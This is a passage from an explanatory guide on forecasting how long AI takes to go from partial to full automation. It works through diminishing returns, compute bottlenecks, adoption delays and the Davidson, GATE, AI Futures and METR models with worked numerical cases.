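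The returns to research, r, measure how quickly this happens:

efficiency of algorithms = (cumulative research effort)^r

Davidson estimates that r is 1.25 for software, and the 2023 baseline uses this figure. Progress depends on the total work done so far, so a year of extra work adds less when more work came before it.

Suppose effort grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year and algorithms have to become 100 times as efficient, a gain of 2 OOMs. Cumulative effort then has to grow by 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 OOMs, or about 40-fold, which takes 14.7 years. If AI makes every researcher eight times as productive overnight, the same gain takes 7.1 years, not the 1.8 years you get by dividing 14.7 by 8. The jump raises yearly effort to the level it would otherwise have reached 8.3 years later, so it can save at most 8.3 years.

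For the same reason, labour uplift has to keep rising to sustain a faster pace. In the worked case, software supplies 0.5 OOMs a year, so with r = 1.25 baseline effort must grow by 0.4 OOMs, or 2.5-fold, a year. If AI doubled research effort on one day and never improved again, software progress would run at twice its baseline speed that day, 1.25 times after a year and 1.09 times after two. In total, the doubling would add about nine months of ordinary software progress. To hold software at twice its baseline speed, AI would have to multiply effort by another 2.5 every year, on top of the baseline growth.

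### The worked case with diminishing returns

The crossing time now has to be calculated step by step. AI still multiplies each day's effort by 1 / (human share)^k, but the boosted effort is now added to a running total. Algorithmic efficiency is that total raised to the power 1.25.

| Stretch | k = 1, no diminishing returns | k = 1, r = 1.25 | k = 3, no diminishing returns | k = 3, r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
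| First OOM | 9.9 months | 10.5 months | 6.2 months | 7.7 months |
| Second OOM | 8.0 months | 10.0 months | 2.7 months | 6.4 months |
| Third OOM | 5.5 months | 9.1 months | 3 weeks | 4.2 months |
| Fourth OOM | 2.1 months | 5.9 months | 1.5 days | 1 month |
| Total | 2.1 years | 3.0 years | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |

Diminishing returns add about a year to the slow case and ten months to the fast case, doubling the length of the fast case. They also remove most of the absurdly high speeds near the end. When people still do a fifth of the research tasks, software improves about 8 times as fast with k = 3, rather than 125 times, and 1.9 times as fast with k = 1, rather than 5 times.

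Diminishing returns slow the crossing of narrow gaps much less than wide ones. With k = 1, they lengthen the crossing of a 1 OOM gap from six months to seven, and that of an 8 OOM gap from 4.2 years to 6.6, which is not far short of the 8 years it would take without help from AI.

The baseline depends on labs' research effort continuing to grow by 0.4 OOMs a year, which multiplies it by 16 over three years. That rate is realistic for now, since figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues show lab headcounts growing two- to threefold a year. But no lab can keep it up for long by hiring. If effort stopped growing and AI gave no help, software would gain about 0.35 OOMs in the first year and 0.21 in the second, instead of 0.5 each year.

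### How large the returns are

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research inputs over the same years.

| Source | Central estimate of r | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 1.25 | | Software against research spending |
| Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly the cost of running models, against lab staff |
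| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | | Training efficiency against lab staff and compute |

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research effort by counting published papers. Their central estimates are about 1.3 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models (90% range 1.1 to 3.2). The lowest figure Tadepalli lists is 0.83, from computer chess.

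Counts of language papers are a poor measure of research effort because they leave out relevant work from other fields. Many language models, for example, use residual connections, which pass information past some of a network's layers and owe a great deal to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers after ChatGPT's release. Compute spending grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. Weighting compute at two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, gives input growth of 1.15. Dividing efficiency growth of about 1.1 by this figure gives an r just under 1.

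The estimates may be too high because, as Chan and colleagues note, compute and software grew together in the years the data cover, so bigger training runs may have made possible some of the gains attributed to better algorithms. But most estimates also leave out gains made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, so the true figure could instead be higher.

Most of the argument over r concerns whether it exceeds 1, because that helps decide whether progress runs away once AI does all the research. For the crossing time the threshold has no special importance. If software's baseline stays at 0.5 OOMs a year, the results are:

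| Returns to research | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |
| r = 1.25 | 3.0 years | 1.6 years |
| r = 2 | 2.7 years | 1.3 years |
| No diminishing returns | 2.1 years | 0.8 years |

Raising r from 1 to 2 shortens the transition by four to six months. Most of the correction comes from including diminishing returns at all, whichever r in this range the forecaster uses.

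### Why fixed chips may cap research

Researchers can rarely tell whether a new method works without testing it, so labs use much of their compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

The square-root rule allows for scarce chips but sets no upper limit on research speed. Critics think there is a limit, because once AI researchers could write and analyse experiments fast enough to keep every chip busy with well-chosen ones, more AI labour would add nothing.

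The formula that earlier described how tasks hold each other back can describe this too, with labour and experiment compute as the two ingredients. Rho now measures how well labour can stand in for chips. If the two have equal weight and the number of chips stays fixed,

research speedup = (½ × (labour uplift)^rho + ½)^(1/rho)

| Rho | Uplift of 2 | Uplift of 10 | Uplift of 100 | Unlimited AI labour |
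|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (square-root rule) | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Minus infinity (strict complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At an uplift of 2, the value of rho hardly matters unless labour and chips are close to strict complements (inputs that can't replace each other at all). At an uplift of 100, research could go twice as fast or ten times as fast, depending on rho. In the worked case with k = 1, the uplift doesn't pass 5 until the last OOM, so a ceiling changes the answer little. With k = 3, the uplift passes 15 halfway across the gap, so a ceiling matters more.

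### The evidence on labour and chips

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, is the main attempt to measure this inside AI labs. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how labs respond when researchers' pay rises relative to the price of compute. If labs switch heavily to compute, then compute and researchers are good substitutes.

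On the simplest measure, compute and researchers can substitute for each other. When wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, labs used about 2.6% more research compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute, assuming that researchers learn little from an experiment unless it is close in size to the largest training runs. The cost of such experiments has risen faster than wages because training runs kept growing, yet labs spent a rising share of their money on them. With this measure, the 2.6 figure falls to −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zero would mean that researchers and experiments are strict complements, so adding researchers without more near-frontier experiments would bring no extra progress.

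The second result depends on a weak assumption. Labs don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run constant, but the method depends on changes in that number. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs.

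Data from other industries suggest a low limit on how much automation could speed up AI research. Estimates of rho for labour and equipment run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and Epoch AI has used a figure for American manufacturing equivalent to −0.4, which would limit AI research to about 6 times its present speed. In the 2025 post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson argues that these estimates are a poor guide. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by about a factor of two, whereas automation would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also describe the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be 6 times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee.

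Davidson also argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Researchers with plenty of AI labour could also test ideas at a smaller scale, design each test more carefully and stop failures early. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that efficiency doesn't make those more numerous because the frontier moves too. But the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. Algorithmic progress didn't slow, as it should have if those experiments had been the bottleneck.

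That last reply is the best, but it shows only that near-frontier experiments weren't the bottleneck in the past. Research staff grew quickly over the same decade, and perhaps labs had more such experiments than they could use.

Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 times today's speed is implausible and puts rho between −0.2 and 0. A commenter on the post objects to the whole method, using the example of a world with today's chips and a single slow researcher called Bob. With rho at about −0.4, Bob could calculate that billions of superhuman researchers would make progress only a few times faster, yet today's workforce already outpaces Bob by far more than that. The formula gives a sensible ceiling only if labour and compute are in balance today, and nobody has shown that they are.

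Ho and Whitfill reach a more pessimistic result without assuming a ceiling. If labs spend two thirds of their research money on compute, and labour and compute combine multiplicatively, then labour has an exponent of about one third. Adding AI labour while the number of chips stays fixed therefore gives a third of the normal returns, which brings all their estimates of r below 1. They propose settling the matter by experiment, for instance by giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers.

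### What scarce chips do to the worked case

The square-root rule halves k. If we also include diminishing returns, going from partial to full automation takes 3.4 years in the slow case and 2.5 years in the fast case. If labour and near-frontier experiments were strict complements, AI's help would not speed this up, and it would take the full 4 years.

Scarce chips also slow software progress because some algorithms help only in large training runs. Epoch AI suggests that a few of these algorithms may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite measurements by Gundlach in which algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the frontier.

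Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this objection, in which better algorithms help only until they have run as far ahead as training compute allows. In the worked case, software could then supply at most half of the 4 OOMs. Physical compute would have to supply the other 2 at 0.5 a year, so the crossing would again take 4 years however good the AI researchers were. The objection affects the fast case much more than the slow one, because the fast case relies far more on software. But labs may have produced algorithms that suit large runs because they expected large runs, and with compute fixed they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

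### Training runs and adoption

Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. This isn't an obstacle while each OOM of effective compute takes most of a year, but in the fast case with diminishing returns, the last OOM takes a month, which is less time than it takes to train a system that uses it.

Labs can reduce the delay from training runs. They can keep improving a model after its main training run instead of starting again, and better algorithms shorten the run needed for a given level of ability. They can also train for less time. Cutting a run from three months to one on the same chips gives up 0.48 OOMs. That is about six months of baseline growth, but only a few weeks' growth at the speeds reached near the end of the fast case, so a shorter run becomes the better choice at that point.

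Some experiments also can't start until others finish. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't produce infinite progress in five minutes, because some discoveries build on the results of earlier ones. The usual formula for r doesn't include this limit, so it overstates how much progress a sudden, large increase in the number of AI researchers could produce.

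Labs also need time to adopt each new system. Davidson expects them to take longer to adopt weak AI than strong AI, because strong AI can help with its own installation. Davidson also thinks the time needed to reassign staff matters most where AI takes over whole jobs, since people who lose only part of a job can carry on with the rest.

A simple way to include these delays is to assume that researchers can use only the AI that was possible three months earlier, and that the 20% system is already in use at the start. On top of diminishing returns, this adds about three months to the slow case and about six to the fast case. A three-month lag can add more than three months because researchers get each system late, which delays the development of the next.

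Davidson lengthened the simulated takeoff by roughly 30% to allow for slow deployment, moving staff and tasks such as gathering data. Adding 30% to the worked case would overcorrect, because labs already spent months training models and collected data during the baseline years, so the 4 years at constant speed include those delays. Delays in using AI can reduce its contribution to zero, but they can't push the crossing past 4 years unless the baseline falls.

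### Chips, data centres and data

The baseline could fall because half of it comes from physical compute, which AI can do little to sustain in time. Manufacturing and construction take years, as Chan and colleagues note, so chips that AI designs during a two- or three-year transition from partial to full automation will mostly arrive after it ends.

Data centre construction can also slow for reasons unrelated to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled $85 billion of projects in three years. If growth in compute dropped from 0.5 to 0.3 OOMs a year, the slow case with diminishing returns would take a little over three and a half years instead of three. This changes the estimate more than halving r from 2 to 1 does.

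Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Labs increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, which works well in mathematics and programming because trainers can check the answers. Much of AI research is programming. Reinforcement learning may work less well in fields such as biology, where checking an answer takes a slow and costly experiment. A shortage of training data would therefore matter most in the last part of Davidson's gap, which includes all cognitive tasks, not just AI research.

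### The corrected estimate

| Brakes included | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Diminishing returns, r = 1.25 | 3.0 years | 1.6 years |
| Also scarce experiment compute | 3.4 years | 2.5 years |
| Also a three-month lag | 3.6 years | 2.9 years |
| Constant speed, for comparison | 4 years | 4 years |

With all the corrections applied, AI's help saves between five months and a little over a year. The slow and fast cases differed by a factor of 2.6 before the corrections and now differ by about a quarter. The strength of AI's help therefore matters less to the corrected estimate than the width of the gap and the baseline growth rate, so a forecaster who has spent most of their effort on k should revisit those two.

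These constraints slow progress at different points in the gap. In the slow case, diminishing returns add less than three weeks to the first OOM and nearly four months to the last, because ideas run out quickly only when progress is fast. Scarce chips similarly add under a month at the start and almost three at the end, and a hard ceiling on research speed would slow progress later still. The length of training runs matters only when an OOM takes a few months or less. Slow adoption and reassigning staff slow progress at the beginning, when AI is weak and people have the most to rearrange. Chip factories and data centres limit the speed of the compute half throughout.

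Applying the rows in order could count the effect of scarce chips twice. An estimate of r based only on researcher numbers may already include some of that effect, because the researchers in the data had to share chips. A forecaster who uses such an estimate and also halves k has probably overcorrected, and the true figure for the worked case would lie between the second and third rows.

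## Run a full simulation with ranges for the inputs

The corrected worked case assumes, among other simplifications, that physical compute grows at a constant rate and that spending on chips doesn't rise as the world gets richer. A simulation lets these quantities change. It calculates every quantity at one moment, uses those values to calculate them all again for a few weeks later, and repeats this step until full automation. Running the whole simulation thousands of times with different inputs gives the forecaster a range instead of a single figure.

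Davidson designed the Full Takeoff Model to do this, and Epoch AI wrote the code.

### One step of the Full Takeoff Model

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes three production functions, which are formulas that calculate output from inputs. They cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines people, equipment and AI, with AI doing the share of tasks it has automated. In software research, the chips used for experiments replace equipment. The output of all three functions in one time step determines the chips, algorithms and automation available in the next.

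This example uses invented numbers to show one step of the simulation, which covers a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. Suppose the largest training run has reached 10^34 effective FLOP, which is halfway across the gap in Davidson's central case on a logarithmic scale. The code places 20% automation at 10^32, 50% at about 10^33.7 and 100% at 10^36, and joins these points with straight lines on that scale, so AI can perform about 56% of cognitive tasks. The code also checks that the available chips could run enough copies, which they nearly always can.

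The next step is software research. Suppose AI raises the labs' research effort to five times what their people would manage alone, after allowing for scarce experiment compute. Suppose also that all past effort equals six years of people working at this year's rate. Five weeks at five times that rate adds half a year's worth, so the total rises by 8.3%. With returns to research of 1.25, algorithms become 1.083^1.25 = 1.105 times as efficient.

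The hardware calculation has the same form. If AI triples the effort and past effort equals 15 years of work, the step adds 0.3 years of work, or 2%. Each doubling of cumulative effort brings five doublings of FLOP per dollar, so a dollar buys 1.02^5 = 1.104 times as much compute. The real model also includes a delay before buyers get the better chips. AI is also doing more of the world's ordinary work, so output grows and some of the extra money goes on chips. In this example, spending on the largest run rises by 2.7%.

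Together these give 1.105 × 1.104 × 1.027 = 1.25. The largest run is now 1.25 × 10^34 effective FLOP, and AI can perform about 58% of tasks. The next step starts with more automation, but also with more past effort, which makes each further gain in software or hardware harder to get.

The simulation also includes the wake-up at 6% automation. After that point, the number of people and machines in hardware research grows by 17% a year instead of about 4%, and the number of software research staff grows by 25% a year instead of about 20%.

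With Davidson's best guess for every input, including a gap of 4 OOMs, going from partial to full automation took 5 years with AI's help instead of 12, about the same speedup as in the toy model.

### Ten thousand runs

Nobody knows the right values for these inputs, so Davidson used a Monte Carlo analysis, running the simulation 10,000 times with values drawn at random. Each input had a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each half. The best guess was therefore the median, and the other two values were the limits.

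The table shows how many years AI took to go from 20% to 100% of tasks. The last column gives Davidson's own probabilities, adjusted for what the model leaves out.

| Percentile | All cognitive tasks | Software and hardware research tasks | Davidson's own view, all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 |
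| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 |

Davidson's own range is wider at both ends. A sudden jump in AI's abilities could make the transition from partial to full automation very short, while delays in deploying AI and moving staff would make it longer.

Research takes longer to automate than the whole economy, even though it is supposed to be easier, because its automation starts earlier. AI reaches 20% of research tasks while it is still giving researchers little help, so the research column includes more of the early period, when progress is slow. By the time AI can do 20% of all tasks, it may already do most research tasks.

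The median of 2.9 years is well below the 5 years of the best-guess run for two reasons. Some runs sampled a large head start for research automation, which shortened the median from about 4 years to 3. Davidson also discarded draws that were inconsistent with the AI that existed at the time, which lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

For example, suppose the computer draws a requirement of 10^32 FLOP for full automation and a gap of 6 OOMs. That puts 20% automation at 10^26 FLOP. The code sets requirements for automation levels below 20% too, and these imply that the largest model of 2022, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, could already automate more than 8% of the economy. Davidson's limit was 1%, so the computer would discard the draw and try again. The same requirement with a gap of 4 OOMs would pass. Wide gaps fail this test much more often than narrow ones, which pulls the median down.

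Results differ slightly between versions of the model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median crossing of 3.6 years, so the first decimal place in these results isn't meaningful.

To show when the acceleration comes in the runs, the next table gives the median doubling time of three quantities in the years before full automation.

| Time before full automation | Software | FLOP per dollar | World output |
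|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21 years |
| 5 years | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 year | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

Most of the change happens in the last two years, as it did in the hand calculation. Davidson warns that the figures for world output are too fast because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it. The software figures, by contrast, now look too slow. Doubling every 1.2 years is 0.25 OOMs a year, about half the baseline rate that researchers have since measured. In the simulation, algorithmic progress took until two years before full automation to reach a speed that real labs had already passed.

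### The inputs that moved the answer

To find out which inputs matter, Davidson moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value and left the others alone. These seven changed the crossing time most, in order:

1. the compute needed to train AGI
2. the width of the gap
3. the parallelisation penalty, meaning how much is lost when more researchers work side by side
4. the returns to software research
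5. how much easier it is to automate research than the rest of the economy
6. bottleneck strength
7. how far extra thinking time can replace training compute.

The compute needed for AGI comes first among the inputs because a low requirement limits how wide the gap between partial and full automation can be, and leaves more room to raise the largest training run's share of the world's chips. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 FLOP to about 10^31, the median time to cross the gap fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and 90% of simulations crossed it within about 6 years.

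The last input on the list covers how far labs can make up for a smaller training run by using more compute to run the model. OpenAI found that letting a model write 100 solutions to a maths problem and pick the best improved its results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Labs with plenty of chips might therefore get the output of AGI from a smaller training run. Davidson thinks this could cut the run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, and including it in his model moved the predicted date of full automation about five years earlier.

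Bottleneck strength ranks only sixth, which agrees with the corrected worked case, where the strength of AI's help mattered less than the gap and the baseline. But changing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter only in combination. In the hand calculation, a ceiling on research speed made little difference with k = 1 but a large one with k = 3.

### A slower crossing that finishes sooner

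In the model, if the compute needed for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap makes the crossing slower but brings full automation sooner, which surprises most people.

For example, suppose full automation takes 8 OOMs more effective compute than today's largest run, and baseline growth is 1 OOM a year. Suppose also that AI doesn't help until it reaches the 20% mark, then helps with k = 1 and no diminishing returns.

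| Gap | Years until AI can do 20% | Years to cross the gap | Years until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 6 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| 4 OOMs | 4 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| 6 OOMs | 2 | 3.2 | 5.2 |

Without any help from AI, every row would take 8 years. With a wide gap, useful AI arrives early and then speeds up research for more of the way to full automation. For the same reason, Davidson thinks full automation will probably come by 2060 unless AGI requires a great deal of compute and the gap is also narrow.

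The size of the effect depends on how much AI helps. In the slow case, after the corrections for diminishing returns, scarce chips and delays, AI saved only about five months on a 4 OOM gap. On those figures, the width of the gap would hardly change the date of full automation.

A critic who read the model's code found that part of the effect comes from how Davidson drew the curve. The code spaces the points below 20% in proportion to the gap between 20% and full automation. If a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need far more compute than expected, they might raise the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 while keeping the 20% mark at 10^32. The gap then grows from 4 OOMs to 7, and the 6% mark, where wake-up happens, falls from about 10^30.7 to 10^29.7. Investors therefore wake up about two and a half years earlier, though nothing the forecaster learned about the hardest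 tasks justifies that change.

The critic rewrote the code so that the early points depend only on the 20% mark. Crossing the 7 OOM gap then took 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson defends the original code by arguing that if tasks are close together above 20%, they are probably close together below it too. That is reasonable when the whole curve is uncertain, but not when the new evidence concerns only the last tasks. A forecaster using the model should set the early points separately.

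The critic's other, more fundamental objection is that whatever widens the gap in the real world may change other inputs as well. "A slower takeoff means earlier AGI" is true inside the model when a user widens the gap and leaves everything else alone. But if AI is hard to fit into most jobs, the gap may be wider, the bottleneck tighter and extra thinking time less useful. When the critic changed those three inputs together and kept the requirement for AGI fixed, the crossing got slower and full automation came later.

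The same goes for Davidson's claim that a crossing of more than ten years requires AGI to be very hard to develop. A shortage of good training data for the harder tasks could discourage investors and lengthen the crossing, even if the compute requirement were modest. The model leaves out training data, so a user who tries different settings and never gets a long crossing with a modest compute requirement has learned little about how likely one is.

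### The same model with faster growth

Later forecasters have either given Davidson's model new inputs or built their own models. A 2025 re-run of Davidson's model used Epoch AI's faster growth rates, and that change alone moved the forecast for full automation from about 2040 to late 2034.

The re-run also lowered the requirement for full automation. It assumed that the best AI of 2024, trained with about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Extending Davidson's curve from that point puts full automation at about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, nearly 4 OOMs below Davidson's guess. With both changes, the central run reached full automation in late 2028. The aggressive case reached it in 2026 and the conservative case in 2035, with an average of about 2030.

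The aggressive case has already proved wrong. In the central case, AI would be able to automate about 10% of research tasks by the end of 2025, well below the 25% to 50% that Thomas Kwa of METR estimated for January 2026. The re-run may therefore have predicted the early stages of automation too late and the final stages too early, as would happen if the gap between partial and full automation is wider than Davidson's.

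### GATE: choosing how much to invest

Epoch AI's *GATE* calculates how fast investment grows, which Davidson assumed. In the model, a planner divides the world's output each year between consumption and investment in chips, research and ordinary machinery, choosing the split that gives households the best possible lifetime consumption. The planner knows from the start that AI will eventually automate everything.

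AI also feeds back into research differently in *GATE*. Software and hardware research depend on how much money the planner puts into them, so AI speeds up research mainly by making the world richer. Extra money has a weak effect, because Epoch AI assumes that ten times the research budget buys only about 2.2 times the effective research labour. Algorithms can also improve by at most a factor of 100,000 from their 2025 level by default, though the range for that limit runs from a factor of 50 to a factor of 100 million.

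With such a planner, investment rises sharply. Epoch AI's summary of *GATE* says that spending on compute may exceed 10% of world output, and that the default settings immediately put 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* highlighted another default result, 23% growth in the world economy in 2027. Actual spending on AI is close to 1% of world output, so *GATE*'s dates depend on far more investment than is being made.

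The user can switch on three kinds of friction: investors are unsure whether full automation is possible, developers don't capture the full benefit of their research, and workers can't move to new tasks. Epoch AI found that even with all three switched on, the world economy would be growing by 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

According to the AI Futures Project, *GATE* reaches AGI in 2034 with its median inputs. Epoch AI says that the outputs are not its own forecasts and that the exact numbers are unreliable. The computer can also settle on a poor solution, so Epoch AI advises users to change an input slightly and see whether the result jumps. *GATE* moves forward one year at a time, so it can't distinguish a four-month crossing from a ten-month one.

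### The AI Futures Model: coding first, then judgement

The AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025. It replaces Davidson's single list of tasks with two abilities. One is coding. The other is research taste, which means choosing good directions, picking the right experiments and learning from the results. The model has three stages:

- AI automates more and more coding, up to the Automated Coder.
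- AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher and people are no longer needed in AI research.
- AI improves itself, until better algorithms bring no further gains.

In the last two stages, the outcome depends on whether AI gets better at choosing what to try faster than ideas get harder to find. With median inputs and no help from extra chips or coding, ideas get harder to find slightly faster than AI's choices improve, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes about 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of runs, AI's choices improve faster, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

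In the simpler model the group had used a few months earlier, AI outperformed human coders in January 2027. The newer model put that date about five years later, in December 2031. About two of those years came from reducing how much AI helps before that point, partly because the earlier model had left out diminishing returns. Another year came from adding experiment compute. Accounting for diminishing returns and experiment compute also slowed the worked case.

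The forecast date for the Automated Coder depends heavily on how the length of coding tasks that AI can complete will grow. METR's Kwa found that changing this one input moves the date from 2028, if each doubling of that length is a little easier than the last, to 2049, if each is equally hard.

### METR's small model

Kwa thought the AI Futures Model, with 33 inputs, was too complicated and too sensitive to that one. The alternative, published in February 2026, has eight. It uses two equations, one for software and one for the automated share, and the second is the S-shaped curve that earlier gave a gap of 3.9 to 10.9 OOMs. The equation for software is

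growth rate of software = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

Here L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research AI has automated, C is compute and S is the efficiency of algorithms. L is divided by 1 − f because people work only on the tasks AI can't do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

One step of a year, using the middle of Kwa's ranges, shows how the parts balance. Software starts at Kwa's estimate for January 2026, 5-fold growth a year, with 40% of research automated. Over the year:

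- researchers double, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.16
- compute grows 2.6-fold, which multiplies it by 1.93
- AI goes from automating 40% of tasks to about 62%, which multiplies it by 1.10
- algorithms are 5 times as efficient, so further gains are harder, which multiplies it by 0.35.

The product is 0.87, so software now grows about 4-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Progress is still very fast, but AI's help doesn't quite make up for ideas getting harder to find. New chips do far more than automation to keep progress fast.

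METR's median date for 99% automation of AI research is in the second half of 2032 or slightly before, and most runs get there by the mid-2030s. The date depends most on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much extra compute each gain in automation takes. It moves past 2036 only if both inputs are at the slow end of their ranges. By 2035, most runs give 300 to 3,000 times today's research output.

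### Why the answers differ

| Model | End point | Where the compute requirement comes from | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | All cognitive tasks | Comparisons with the brain | Median crossing 2.9 years; full automation in 2043 |
| Re-run with faster growth (2025) | All cognitive tasks | What AI could do in 2024 | About 2030 |
| *GATE* (2025) | All tasks in the economy | Comparisons with the brain | 2034 |
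| AI Futures Model (2025) | Outperforming human coders | Length of coding tasks AI can do | End of 2031 |
| METR's small model (2026) | 99% of AI research | What AI could do in January 2026 | About 2032 |

The last three answers give similar dates, but for different milestones. AI that outperforms human coders may still be poor at choosing experiments, and AI that does 99% of AI research may be far from doing a lawyer's job. If all three dates were right, the models would give different predictions of what happens afterwards.

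Most of these answers are dates, so a forecaster who wants a crossing time has to subtract the starting date. Kwa's METR model starts in January 2026 with about 37% of research automated and takes more than six years to reach 99%, while the worked case takes 3.6 years from 20% after every correction. Effective compute grows at about the same speed in both. With the middle of Kwa's range for the steepness of the curve, going from 37% to 99% takes about 6.3 OOMs, or close to 1 OOM a year. Kwa's model takes longer because its curve has a long tail.

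### Drawing inputs that go together

A forecaster can run a small version of this kind of analysis in a spreadsheet. The main choice is which inputs to correlate, because drawing each one independently can make the range of results too narrow or too wide.

Davidson linked several of the inputs. If spending on software research grows fast, spending on chips probably does too. A high compute requirement for AGI tends to go with a wide gap, since hard tasks may need compute-intensive kinds of training. It also tends to go with slower growth in investment, because developers start from a higher level of spending. Wide gaps therefore tend to come with slow growth, and both lengthen the transition from partial to full automation.

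The worked case shows how much this matters. Suppose the gap has a median of 4 OOMs and an 80% chance of being between 2 and 8, and that baseline growth has a median of 1 OOM a year and an 80% chance of being between 0.5 and 2. Leaving out AI's help, the crossing time is the gap divided by the growth rate. If both inputs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the results are:

| How the gap and growth are related | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
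|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps tend to come with fast growth (correlation 0.5) | 2.0 years | 4 years | 8.0 years |
| No relation | 1.5 years | 4 years | 10.7 years |
| Wide gaps tend to come with slow growth (correlation −0.5) | 1.2 years | 4 years | 13.3 years |

The median is the same in every row, but the 90th percentile in the last row is five years later than in the first. The values in the last row come from two random numbers, a and b, drawn from a standard bell curve. The gap is 4 × 2^(a/1.28), and growth is 2^((−0.5a + 0.87b)/1.28). Each pair of gap and growth values can then go through the step-by-step calculation with diminishing returns instead of a simple division.

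If the two inputs are unrelated, combining their extremes instead of sampling gives a range far wider than an 80% range. The widest gap with the slowest growth gives 16 years, and the narrowest gap with the fastest growth gives 1 year, but there is only a 1% chance at each end that both inputs are at least that extreme. Linking the inputs too strongly also makes the range too wide. Davidson suspects that the correlations in the 10,000 runs were too strong and made the tails too extreme, while the firm limits on each input had the opposite effect.

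The forecaster should discard draws that contradict what AI can already do, as Davidson did, but with limits that describe current AI. The forecaster also has to avoid using the same evidence twice. Davidson avoided this by never redrawing the compute requirement for AGI, because Cotra had already adjusted that distribution to reflect how far AI was from full automation.

### Reporting the range

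Readers need the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the two end points, and whether the tasks are those of the whole economy or only of AI research. They also need to know which runs the forecaster left out. Davidson's crossing times cover only runs that reached full automation before 2100, and at least a tenth of runs didn't. Counting those runs as very long crossings would have raised the upper percentiles.

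The forecaster should report the model's output separately from any adjustment made by judgement, so that readers who trust the model more can use the original figures. With Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, which Lifland moved to mid-2032 to allow for a shortage of data and undiscovered mistakes in the model. But Lifland raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

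With 1,000 runs, the estimated 10th percentile will usually fall between the true 8th and 12th percentiles, which is accurate enough for inputs this uncertain. Running the same ranges through a different curve is a better use of time than adding runs. Switching from a straight line to Kwa's S-shaped curve can add several OOMs to the gap, and more samples from the straight line wouldn't reveal that.

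## Check the estimate against measured acceleration

The simulations sample the strength of AI's help from wide ranges because nobody outside the labs had measured it until late 2026. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. A forecaster can compare that figure with the speeds in the worked case to see where in the gap it would place Anthropic.

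### What METR found at Anthropic

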